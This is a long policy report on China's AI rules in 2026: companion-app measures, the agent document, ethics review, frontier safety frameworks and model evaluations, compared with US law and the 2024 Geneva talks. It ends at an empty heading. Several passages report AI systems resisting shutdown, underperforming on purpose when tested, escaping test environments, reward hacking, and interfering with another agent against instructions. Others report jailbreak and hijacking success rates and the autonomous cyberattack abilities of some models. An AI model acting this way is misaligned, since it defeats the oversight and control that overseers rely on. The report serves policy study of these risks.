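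The largest companies withdrew features instead of adapting them. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its "agents" on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed theirs on 15 July. Many of these agents were actually characters that users had built, with a name, a role and sometimes a copy of the user's voice. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, explained that platforms feared cases in which a tool gradually acquires an emotional memory and becomes a companion. With so many user-made agents to check, removing the feature was safer.

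Tian Feng, who runs an AI research institute, pointed to the user thresholds, which platforms of that size easily exceed, and to the platforms' responsibility for every character their users make. Tian also said that Shanghai's cyberspace office had removed 14,000 non-compliant agents. The CAC's national campaign against AI misuse also reported 14,000 products that month, so the Shanghai figure may be a mix-up.

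Legal risk was probably not the only motive. Doubao's notice on 3 July mentioned only an adjustment to its functions, and the company had started to charge for some features in late June, mainly for office work. Segye Ilbo, citing Bloomberg, reported posts by users who said they had lost a relationship of several years overnight and could not stop crying. As a side effect, the rules against emotional dependence had abruptly cut off people who were already dependent. The measures require advance notice when a service closes but set no minimum period. Doubao gave 12 days' notice and kept the data available until 15 October.

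### Are the companion measures too vague, too intrusive or too costly?

Xue blames much of the retreat on the term "sustained emotional interaction". People understand "emotion" differently, and a company that cannot tell what the term covers may prefer to stop the service. Zhang Linghan thinks the duties that follow are the greater difficulty, because no one has quantified when a design "induces" addiction or when a user's distress calls for intervention. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) add that the measures do not distinguish clearly between companies that deal with users directly and those that supply the technology. They also find the grouping of vulnerable users crude and want the rules to take a person's mental condition into account.

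Defenders answer that the uncertainty will shrink. Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Economic Information Daily (2026) that the next steps are more detailed supervision, supporting standards and government-backed "sandboxes", where companies can test a service under supervision. Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, expects the measures to push companies away from maximising the time users spend and towards products with healthier limits. Xue doubts that AI agents in general will suffer, since companionship is only one use of them. The exemptions protect ordinary tools fairly well, but they help much less with platforms where millions of users write their own characters, which is where the closures happened.

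Age checks tend to intrude more on privacy as they become more accurate. A tick box collects almost no personal information, but it stops almost nobody. A reliable check makes adults prove who they are to a company that also stores their most intimate conversations. On Xue's reading, the company must then watch verified adults for signs of childishness, and the crisis duty requires it to scan what they write in any case.

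Defenders can reply that the text makes privacy a condition of both duties. It gives users the right to copy and delete their chats, and it bars companies from training models on sensitive personal information in them without separate consent. Companies can pass chats to third parties only with the consent of the person concerned or a legal basis, so the safeguards protect users better against advertisers than against the police. Real-name checks were already compulsory under the 2023 deep synthesis rules, so the added intrusion is smaller than it first appears.

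The same problem is worse for robots, which bring cameras and microphones into the home. One manufacturer announced more than 13,000 orders for a lifelike full-size robot before its June launch event ended, according to Legal Daily (2026). The law professor Zhang Li recommended in the newspaper that such machines process data on the device where possible, show clearly when a sensor is on and give the owner an easy way to turn it off. The measures contain no rules specific to robots.

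The effect on small firms is harder to judge. An app with 50 users needs a launch assessment just as Doubao does. The measures ease the burden a little by tying the number of moderators and the technical controls to the type and size of the service. But a large platform can drop its companions and sell office tools, while a firm such as Harbour's maker has nothing else to sell. MoMood's suspension, which began nearly two months before the rules took effect, suggests how much compliance can affect such a company.

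### Does the document on AI agents bind companies?

The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued their *Implementation Opinions* on agents on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates all 38 points. Ten deal with security and governance. Nineteen describe uses the ministries want to encourage, in areas such as power grids, crop pests and legal documents, and the rest concern technology, standards and the industry.

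The sixth point, which drew the most attention, calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know and the final say even when an agent acts autonomously, and an agent may not go beyond what its user has authorised.

An agent asked to arrange a trip might compare trains by itself, buy a ticket within a budget the user has approved, and leave the cancellation of an existing hotel booking to the user. This sorting is only an illustration. The document does not assign any actions to the three levels, so a developer could not look up whether the agent may cancel the booking. Geopolitechs lists similar open questions, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, write to customers or approve loans.

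Under the document, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's regulator will decide where agents may be used in "sensitive sectors and key industries", and will use filing, testing and product recalls in line with the law. The document does not list those sectors, but Geopolitechs expects them to include finance, health care, courts and energy. For entertainment and office work, the ministries intend to rely on companies' own assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

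Reports disagree about how binding the document is. The news site Forkast called it a regulation under which developers "must categorize" every agent action into one of the three levels. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) described it as high-level opinions that prepare for later rules, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) called it "guidelines".

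The text supports Trivium and Xinhua. The companion measures are a numbered ministerial order with an effective date and a penalties clause, and the agent document has none of these. Its closing part tasks the three issuing bodies with refining "supporting policies", and its governance points tell officials to study, explore or encourage. Forkast's mistake is understandable. In the Chinese original, which the newsletter Sinocism printed beside an English version, points typically begin with a verb and name no subject, so a sentence about setting boundaries can look like an order to developers when, in context, it describes work for the government to organise.

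The document therefore guides policy but does not by itself bind companies. A company could ignore the three levels without breaking any rule in the document, though it could still break the generative AI measures or the law on personal information if its agent misused data. The ministries can make parts of the plan compulsory later, and they want mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, media and public security. A developer that hopes to sell to a hospital or a bank already has good commercial reasons to design for the three levels.

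### Ethics review reaches research before release

The research exemption in the 2023 generative AI measures left a gap, which the *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* partly fill. The industry ministry and nine other bodies adopted the new measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's record, and published them in early April. The measures took effect immediately, according to Han Kun's April analysis (2026). They apply to universities and research institutes as well as companies. Research or development work can itself trigger a review, so a laboratory that never releases its model can still need one.

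Chinese science policy already relied on institutions to review themselves. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces the approach to government opinions of 2022 and general review measures of 2023. Under the new measures, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks set up an ethics committee or commission an outside service centre. According to GMT8 Press's English version, the reviewers consider whether the work has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) also lists fairness, controllability and the criteria for choosing training data.

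Some work must also go to outside experts. The industry newspaper 中国电子报 lists the development of:

- human-machine fusion systems with a strong influence on people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

The organisation's own committee or service centre reviews the project first, and the organisation then applies for the expert check. Central state-owned companies and bodies directly under central ministries apply to the ministry in charge, and all others apply to the local authorities. The experts examine whether the first opinion was lawful and reasonable, and reply within 30 days. The committee or centre then makes the final decision based on their reply. It must generally review the project again at least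 every six months, and repeat the whole procedure if the ethical risks change significantly.

One weakness of the procedure is that the experts check another body's opinion and, as far as the newspaper reported, don't test the system itself. Another is that the final decision goes back to a committee that may consist of the developer's own staff, who will be reluctant to stop a project on which their employer has spent heavily. Still, requiring the risks to be written down and shown to outsiders gives researchers who have doubts a written record they can cite.

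The measures were issued as a joint notice, which ranks below the order used for the companion measures, and Xinhua's English report called them a "guideline". Unlike the agent document, though, they put duties on institutions. They also have a political purpose. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introducing its translation of the August 2025 draft, described the aim as ensuring that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the Communist Party-led social order. The category on public opinion is broad enough to cover a general chatbot still in development. It would cover a very capable model because of the model's influence on opinion, regardless of how dangerous its other abilities were.

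Harbour has to take part too, since the companion measures require every provider to have a system for ethics review. It is less clear whether it needs the outside experts. Latham & Watkins summarises the first category on the list as high-risk activities that affect behaviour, emotions or health, which sounds like a companion app. But the term "human-machine fusion" suggests something closer to a device on or in the body. If the local authorities read the category broadly, a firm of 25 people would face a 30-day check of the project and another review every six months.

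The ministries expected this complaint, and the measures provide for extra support for small and medium-sized firms, including testing, advice and certification services meant to lower their costs. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the industry ministry launched a pilot programme in May to work out how reviews and services should run. The programme starts in the provinces and cities that host national pilot zones for AI, so small firms elsewhere may have to comply with the measures before they get this help.

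## Does China regulate the development of the most capable models?

China mostly does not regulate their development. A Chinese company can train a frontier model, connect it to tools and use it internally without any binding requirement to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Heavier duties begin when the company offers the model to the public, and they concern content, data and the treatment of users.

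President Trump made a much broader claim in a Fox News interview in September 2026, saying that "China doesn't have guardrails" and that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. This is wrong as a description of Chinese AI services, because providers must test their services, label AI-generated content and file with regulators.

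The remark about Xi is partly true, because the state has more control over the laboratories than the AI rules suggest. The Beijing developer Z.ai used to keep a public list of software flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found. It took the list down and now says it will publish through state vulnerability databases instead, according to the Australian analyst Alex Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

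In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis argued that Beijing's binding rules govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require assessments triggered by a model's capabilities. The Indian Express reported the firm's findings in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Much of the argument about China's "guardrails" goes wrong because people cite voluntary state guidance on severe risk, and company promises that no regulator enforces, as if they were rules.

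### Where the binding rules stop

While a model is being trained in China, general data and security laws apply, and perhaps an ethics review, but no amount of computing power or test score triggers further duties. This is true even if the model turns out to be very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

If the laboratory then offers the model as a chatbot, the model must pass the security assessment, but nobody has to measure how well it can attack a computer network.

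The laboratory could also make the model "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download its parameters, change them and run the model on their own machines. Most leading Chinese developers release models this way. The 2023 measures regulate services, and it is doubtful whether posting files for download counts as one. Most developers also run a chatbot or sell access, so they file anyway. But filing covers the developer's own service, and the CAC cannot recall copies already downloaded abroad.

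### Framework 2.0 on misuse and loss of control

The main state guidance on severe risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. China's computer emergency response centre and TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released version 2.0 in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's contributors included people from leading laboratories and universities and from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The framework pairs nearly thirty risks with technical countermeasures, by the paper's count.

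The drafters warned that extremists could obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI systems that look up documents before they answer. Their countermeasure is to keep sensitive data in these fields out of the training material. This makes sense for weapon recipes and designs but works less well for general biology, which medical models need and weapon makers could also use.

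The drafters also addressed open-weight models, which officials had mostly encouraged until then. They pointed out that a defect in a base model spreads to everything built on it, and that criminals can adapt an open model more easily than they can train their own. Sheehan and Singer called the proposed remedy unsatisfying, since it amounts to a sentence saying that developers should better assess inherited flaws.

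Loss of control is more prominent. An appendix on trustworthy AI starts with the principle that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and the drafters recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, they also considered that an advanced system might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In a commentary quoted by China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Neither the appendix nor the countermeasures explain how a developer can prove that a circuit breaker works on a model that resists it.

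Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Sector regulators can adapt the grades to their fields. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, stressed in its briefing *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the recommendations now cover each stage of a system's life.

Sheehan and Singer compared the non-binding document to the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expected China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Some evidence supports this expectation. Four months after version 1.0 appeared in 2024, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and the labelling rules were in force by September 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee began recruiting organisations to write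 a formal standard on risk grades. However, labelling is a content control, which the Party wanted anyway. The guidance on weapons and loss of control has not yet become binding in the same way.

### What changed in version 3.0

In September 2026 TC260 replaced the document with its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface warns that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that the speed and direction of progress may exceed what people can foresee and control. Version 2.0 discussed loss of control mainly as a possibility, but version 3.0 describes cases. Citing industry reports, it says that some models altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and that others deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. In one case, which closely resembles the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a model escaped its isolated test environment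 and entered a real outside system to get a better score.

The committee therefore added autonomous cyberattacks to the risks, meaning attacks that an agent starts by itself while pursuing a legitimate task. The general principles also mention research into common criteria for catastrophic risks, which shows the drafters do not think such criteria exist yet.

According to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, the annexes divide risks into five levels and tell organisations to give each AI agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve dangerous operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials when they retire it.

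In the same list of inherent risks, TC260 includes a supply-chain risk aimed at Washington, that other countries' export controls will cut off chips and software. TC260 counts both this and models that deceive their evaluators as matters of *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security.

Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but is a benchmark that regulators may follow. A company can therefore ignore it without breaking a rule, but doing so is still risky. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a data and technology centre under the CAC, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that one practical obstacle is that China still lacks regular professional testing of safety guardrails, and for poisoned training data and backdoors in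 open-source components.

Some of this guidance may become compulsory. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in The Standard. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the world's first. If the drafters keep the framework's material on loss of control, developers will face their first binding technical requirements on the subject.

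### Emergency plans and incident reports

China's emergency planning includes AI, but mainly as a task for officials. In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a revised National Emergency Response Plan, which covers disasters from earthquakes to epidemics and lists AI security among the risks that authorities must prepare for. Two months later Xi called for AI risk warning and emergency response systems, but neither step requires developers to do anything.

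The duty to report comes from general cybersecurity rules. Under the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, anyone who runs a network in China must report an incident that officials would class as "relatively major" or worse. The examples include a leak of personal data about more than a million people and direct losses above 5 million yuan (about US$700,000). The deadlines are short:

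| Who reports | To whom | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | The authority that protects their sector, and the police | 1 hour |
| Central Party and state bodies | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| All other network operators | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |
| Sector authorities, for major incidents | The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security | 30 minutes after they receive the report |

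The operator must also send a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

These rules would require reports of some AI accidents. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report it within hours. It is less clear whether the laboratory that lost control of the agent would also have to report, because the measures are written for the operator whose network suffers the incident. A safety regulator would most want to hear about near misses, such as a model hiding its abilities from testers or trying and failing to copy itself, but these might cause no damage to report.

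The reports also stay inside the government. Colville pointed out that the measures do not require public disclosure, and that no comprehensive federal rule in the United States requires it either. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, expects that Beijing would withhold information about a serious AI incident, as it did with COVID-19. She said this on the Trivium China Podcast, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

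### The general AI law

A general AI law could close these gaps, but China does not have one. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise of legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. In 2026, China's economic planners revived the idea by calling for faster work on a law.

Legal scholars have already proposed how such a law could reach developers. In March 2024, a group around Zhang Linghan's institute published an unofficial draft law that placed extra duties on "critical AI". This category included systems used in important infrastructure and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. The draft would have set roughly the kind of capability threshold that SemiAnalysis found missing.

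Schaefer thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously and plans much more regulation, but rejects calls to slow down because it does not accept that Chinese progress is the problem. This fits the last four years, in which ministries quickly regulated each new use of AI but not the training of models.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese companies have promised more than the law requires. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside American and other companies. The signatories promised to publish a framework setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. The Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI signed later.

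In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of commitments through the AI Industry Alliance, a body tied to the industry ministry's research academy. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety. The commitments include no penalties, deadline or outside checks.

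Two months later, at the time of the Paris AI summit, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a network of existing bodies, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and it represents China in exchanges with other countries' AI safety institutes. In July 2025 the association published a fuller version of the companies' commitments. Unlike CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, it is not a government office with its own testing staff. It has no power over the companies.

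The most detailed Chinese plan for frontier risk comes from a laboratory and a research group, not a leading commercial developer. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with two kinds of limits. A "red line" is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a "yellow line" is an early warning, defined as a concrete way a model could bring that outcome about.

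Assessors decide where a model stands by looking at where it runs, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities the harm would require. For example, a criminal using a model with internet access would still need it to be able to write working attack code. A model below the yellow line can be released with routine precautions. One past the yellow line needs tighter safeguards and controlled access, and one past a red line should not be deployed or developed further until the risk falls.

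The laboratory then applied the method to Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risk, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line in 2025, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risk. Tests of newer models have since superseded the reassuring result on cyberattack.

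The record on the Seoul promise is poor. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, listed twelve published policies, including policies from companies in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from mainland China.

### What laboratories publish before a release

To measure openness directly, SemiAnalysis collected 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for safety results in the documents published with each. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6%. Only nine models had results by the day of launch.

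According to the news site Arab48, SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it was a figure or a substantive finding about a named model, on matters such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous abilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model did not count, and a flagship's result did not count for its smaller versions. The last rule makes the percentage look worse, because Chinese companies often release one model in many sizes. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies and stressed that unpublished tests may exist. It gave no comparable figure for American developers.

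It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with public tests of dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and loss of control. This finding depends much less on how one counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

DeepSeek says in a public document that it evaluates safety, tests its models by attacking them and manages risk internally, but outsiders cannot match those statements to a particular release. Regulators know more than the public because companies file assessments with them, but those assessments need not include a test of whether a model can help build a weapon.

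Chinese technical papers are more open about "reward hacking", in which an agent raises its score in a way its makers did not intend. Colville found papers describing agents that used network access left open in their test environment, and others that crashed internal systems. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that training towards an imperfect goal inevitably produces such behaviour. None of the papers reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside party.

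### How dangerous are recent Chinese models?

The fullest public tests come from the American and British governments. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When given jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, the DeepSeek models gave harmful answers in 95–100% of tests and the American models in 5–12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also found the DeepSeek models far easier to hijack, meaning that hostile text in an email or document could make an agent act against its user.

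DeepSeek's next generation of models did no better in a private test. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that even low-skilled attackers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards in 98–100% of attempts, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results for what was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It was more willing than the American models to answer sensitive biology questions, though less willing than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how often and how fully it answered these questions, but not whether the answers were correct.

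GLM-5.2's safeguards against hacking depended heavily on how requests were worded. CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The tasks avoided openly hostile language, and the model never refused. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyberattack ability, hijacking or safeguards.

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, the newest model of the Beijing company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

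| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on writing attacks for 41 browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company | 11 | 17 | 28.5 on average |

A human expert would need about 20 hours for the simulated attack. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released American models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. A real company would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders and did not penalise actions likely to be detected. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

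One reason for caution about these tests is that CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. In the spring CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and described a widening gap, whereas an independent index showed a steady one. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that China's lag had shrunk from between six and ten months in 2025 to about four months in some cases.

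CAISI also ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters the companies add to their own services, but left the American companies' filters on for the safeguard tests. This is the right way to test for misuse, because an attacker can also run an open-weight model without those filters, though it would be an unfair way to compare two chatbots. An attacker can also alter the model to remove its refusals, so the refusal rates are a best case, and the model's capabilities matter more than its refusal training once a developer has published the weights.

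Results also vary widely between American models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published new results on attacks that slip hostile instructions into a request. The attacks succeeded under 3% of the time against two versions of Google's Gemini 4, 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 94.3% of the time, the highest rate, against a model from the American company Nvidia.

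Chinese evaluators have begun to publish too. In October the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as an agent, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model did better than earlier V4 systems on blackmail and on access to dangerous tools. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut that to 2%. In a long task, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

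TC260 had described this kind of resistance in its framework a month earlier, citing industry reports. Fangcun's members come mainly from Tsinghua University, and the group received no money or special access from DeepSeek, so its findings are hard to dismiss as foreign hostility. Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested, which could make the 39% figure too high or too low.

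The state's own testing is more commercial. In 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research arm, invited companies to register for safety assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* listed tests of coding models, development platforms and AI smartphones. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away.

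### Are American developers under stricter duties?

In the United States, rules on severe risks from the most capable models come mainly from California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above US$500 million.

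| | China | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Offering a service to the public | Computing power used in training, and revenue |
| Plan for severe risk | Recommended | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Before release | Content tests, which the regulator sees | A public report; large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Incident reports | Within 1 to 4 hours, for serious damage to networks or data | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
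| Largest fine | 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million) | US$1 million per violation |

The Chinese deadlines are much shorter, but California's law, SB 53, covers events that the Chinese rules would not. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, even if nobody has been hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 does not let officials block a model, while the CAC can order a service to stop. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

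Federal rules require much less. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that gave agencies 30 days to vet risky models before release, according to Mint's *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face*. Trump had ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. On 19 November 2026 he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. State AI laws are therefore the strongest evidence for his claim that America has guardrails and China does not, but his administration has tried to remove them.

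SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, so a Chinese developer could in principle fall under it. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was US$105 million, well below the threshold for the heavier duties. Alibaba and Tencent earn far more than the threshold, and would be subject to those duties if they trained a model above the computing limit.

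## What came of the first government talks, from 2023 to 2025?

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had promised them. The meeting ended without an agreement or a joint text. The two governments never held a second round, and they did not agree to resume talks until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

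### The promise at Woodside

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, an estate about 40 km south of San Francisco. Biden stressed that the two countries were competitors, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), but the leaders also looked for ways to work together. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) listed three main agreements: to restore military contacts, to stop the export of fentanyl ingredients from China, and to hold government talks on AI.

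The promise on AI was vague. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment called it modest and noted that the two sides had not made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover. The White House tied the talks to "the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improving AI safety. The Chinese statement listed AI as an area for cooperation, alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics. So although Washington could say it had secured talks about safety, Beijing had promised only to talk about AI, which could easily include chips.

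Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi were sincere. He recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that in private both men seemed to accept that AI required some cooperation, and that they authorised it. But they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. The newspaper also reported that both men appeared convinced of the need for an emergency line on AI, almost three years before the governments agreed to set up the incident channel.

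### Two agendas for one meeting

Officials spent months preparing. The day before the meeting, the White House announced that the two governments would discuss how they "understand and seek to address the risks of advanced AI systems". Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported a broader agenda from the Chinese Foreign Ministry, which included the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern", a category that left China free to bring up almost anything.

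Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and expected no joint statement, according to Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*. They also planned to ask how each country defines "risk" and "safety", which was a sensible place to start because Chinese has one word for both safety and security.

A senior US official also told reporters that the talks would not promote joint technical work of any kind and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Those policies included the export controls, the main subject China wanted to discuss.

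### Seven hours in Geneva

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the US delegation. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their Chinese counterpart was Yang Tao, a career diplomat who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a hotel, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2024).

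The rest of the Chinese team came from the science ministry, the economic planning commission (NDRC), the industry ministry, the Party's central foreign affairs office and the CAC. Four of these bodies had jointly issued the generative AI measures the year before. The American team included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls.

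The Americans wanted to talk about what the most advanced systems might do. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the chip controls. The newspaper wrote that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, which is hard to reconcile with the cautious briefings their officials had given. Perhaps they hoped for a serious technical discussion, even though they expected no agreement.

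Before the meeting, a senior American official told reporters that China was deploying AI in civilian, military and security work in ways that undermined the United States and its allies, and that the US delegation would raise this. So both sides spent part of the day complaining about the other's conduct.

Bloomberg reported that officials on both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer, but neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its account of the meeting.

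### How the two readouts differ

The White House published the American readout as *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry posted its own on the WeChat blog of Yang's department, and Geopolitechs translated it in full.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other matters of concern |
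| Description of the talks | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions on China in AI |
| International rules | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the United Nations |
| Conclusions credited to both sides | None | AI brings opportunities and risks; both will carry out what the presidents agreed |
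| Date for another meeting | None | None |

The American statement did not mention China's complaint about chip controls, and the Chinese statement did not mention Washington's accusation that Beijing had misused AI. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* for the Associated Press, noted that Watson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant. They mentioned China's camera and online surveillance as background, not as her explanation.

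The Chinese wording on restrictions also sounds harsher in some English versions than in others. In Geopolitechs's version, China took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government's English website carried, uses "restrictions and repression".

The two governments also disagreed about who should lead on international rules. Keaten and Chan noted that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. American officials preferred to build consensus on principles they had already been promoting, though they had also worked through the UN, where both countries co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI in March 2024.

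Only the Chinese ministry attributed any conclusions to both sides. It said they recognized that AI brings opportunities as well as risks, which was hardly in dispute, and that they would carry out the Woodside consensus, which was itself an earlier promise to talk. Geopolitechs described the outcome as very limited consensus with no material result.

### Why no second round followed

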